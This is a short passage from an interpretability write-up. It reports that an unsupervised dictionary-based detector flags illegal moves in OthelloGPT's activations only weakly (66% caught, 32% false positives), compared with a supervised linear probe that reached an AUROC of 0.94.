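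The improvement shows that a dictionary can make rule-breaking easier to detect even when nobody knows which features are responsible. The detector is still weak. At its best threshold on raw activations, it caught 66% of the illegal moves but also flagged 32% of the legal ones. A linear probe that Cao and colleagues trained with labels reached an AUROC of 0.94, so the detector misses most of the information about legality in OthelloGPT's activations.
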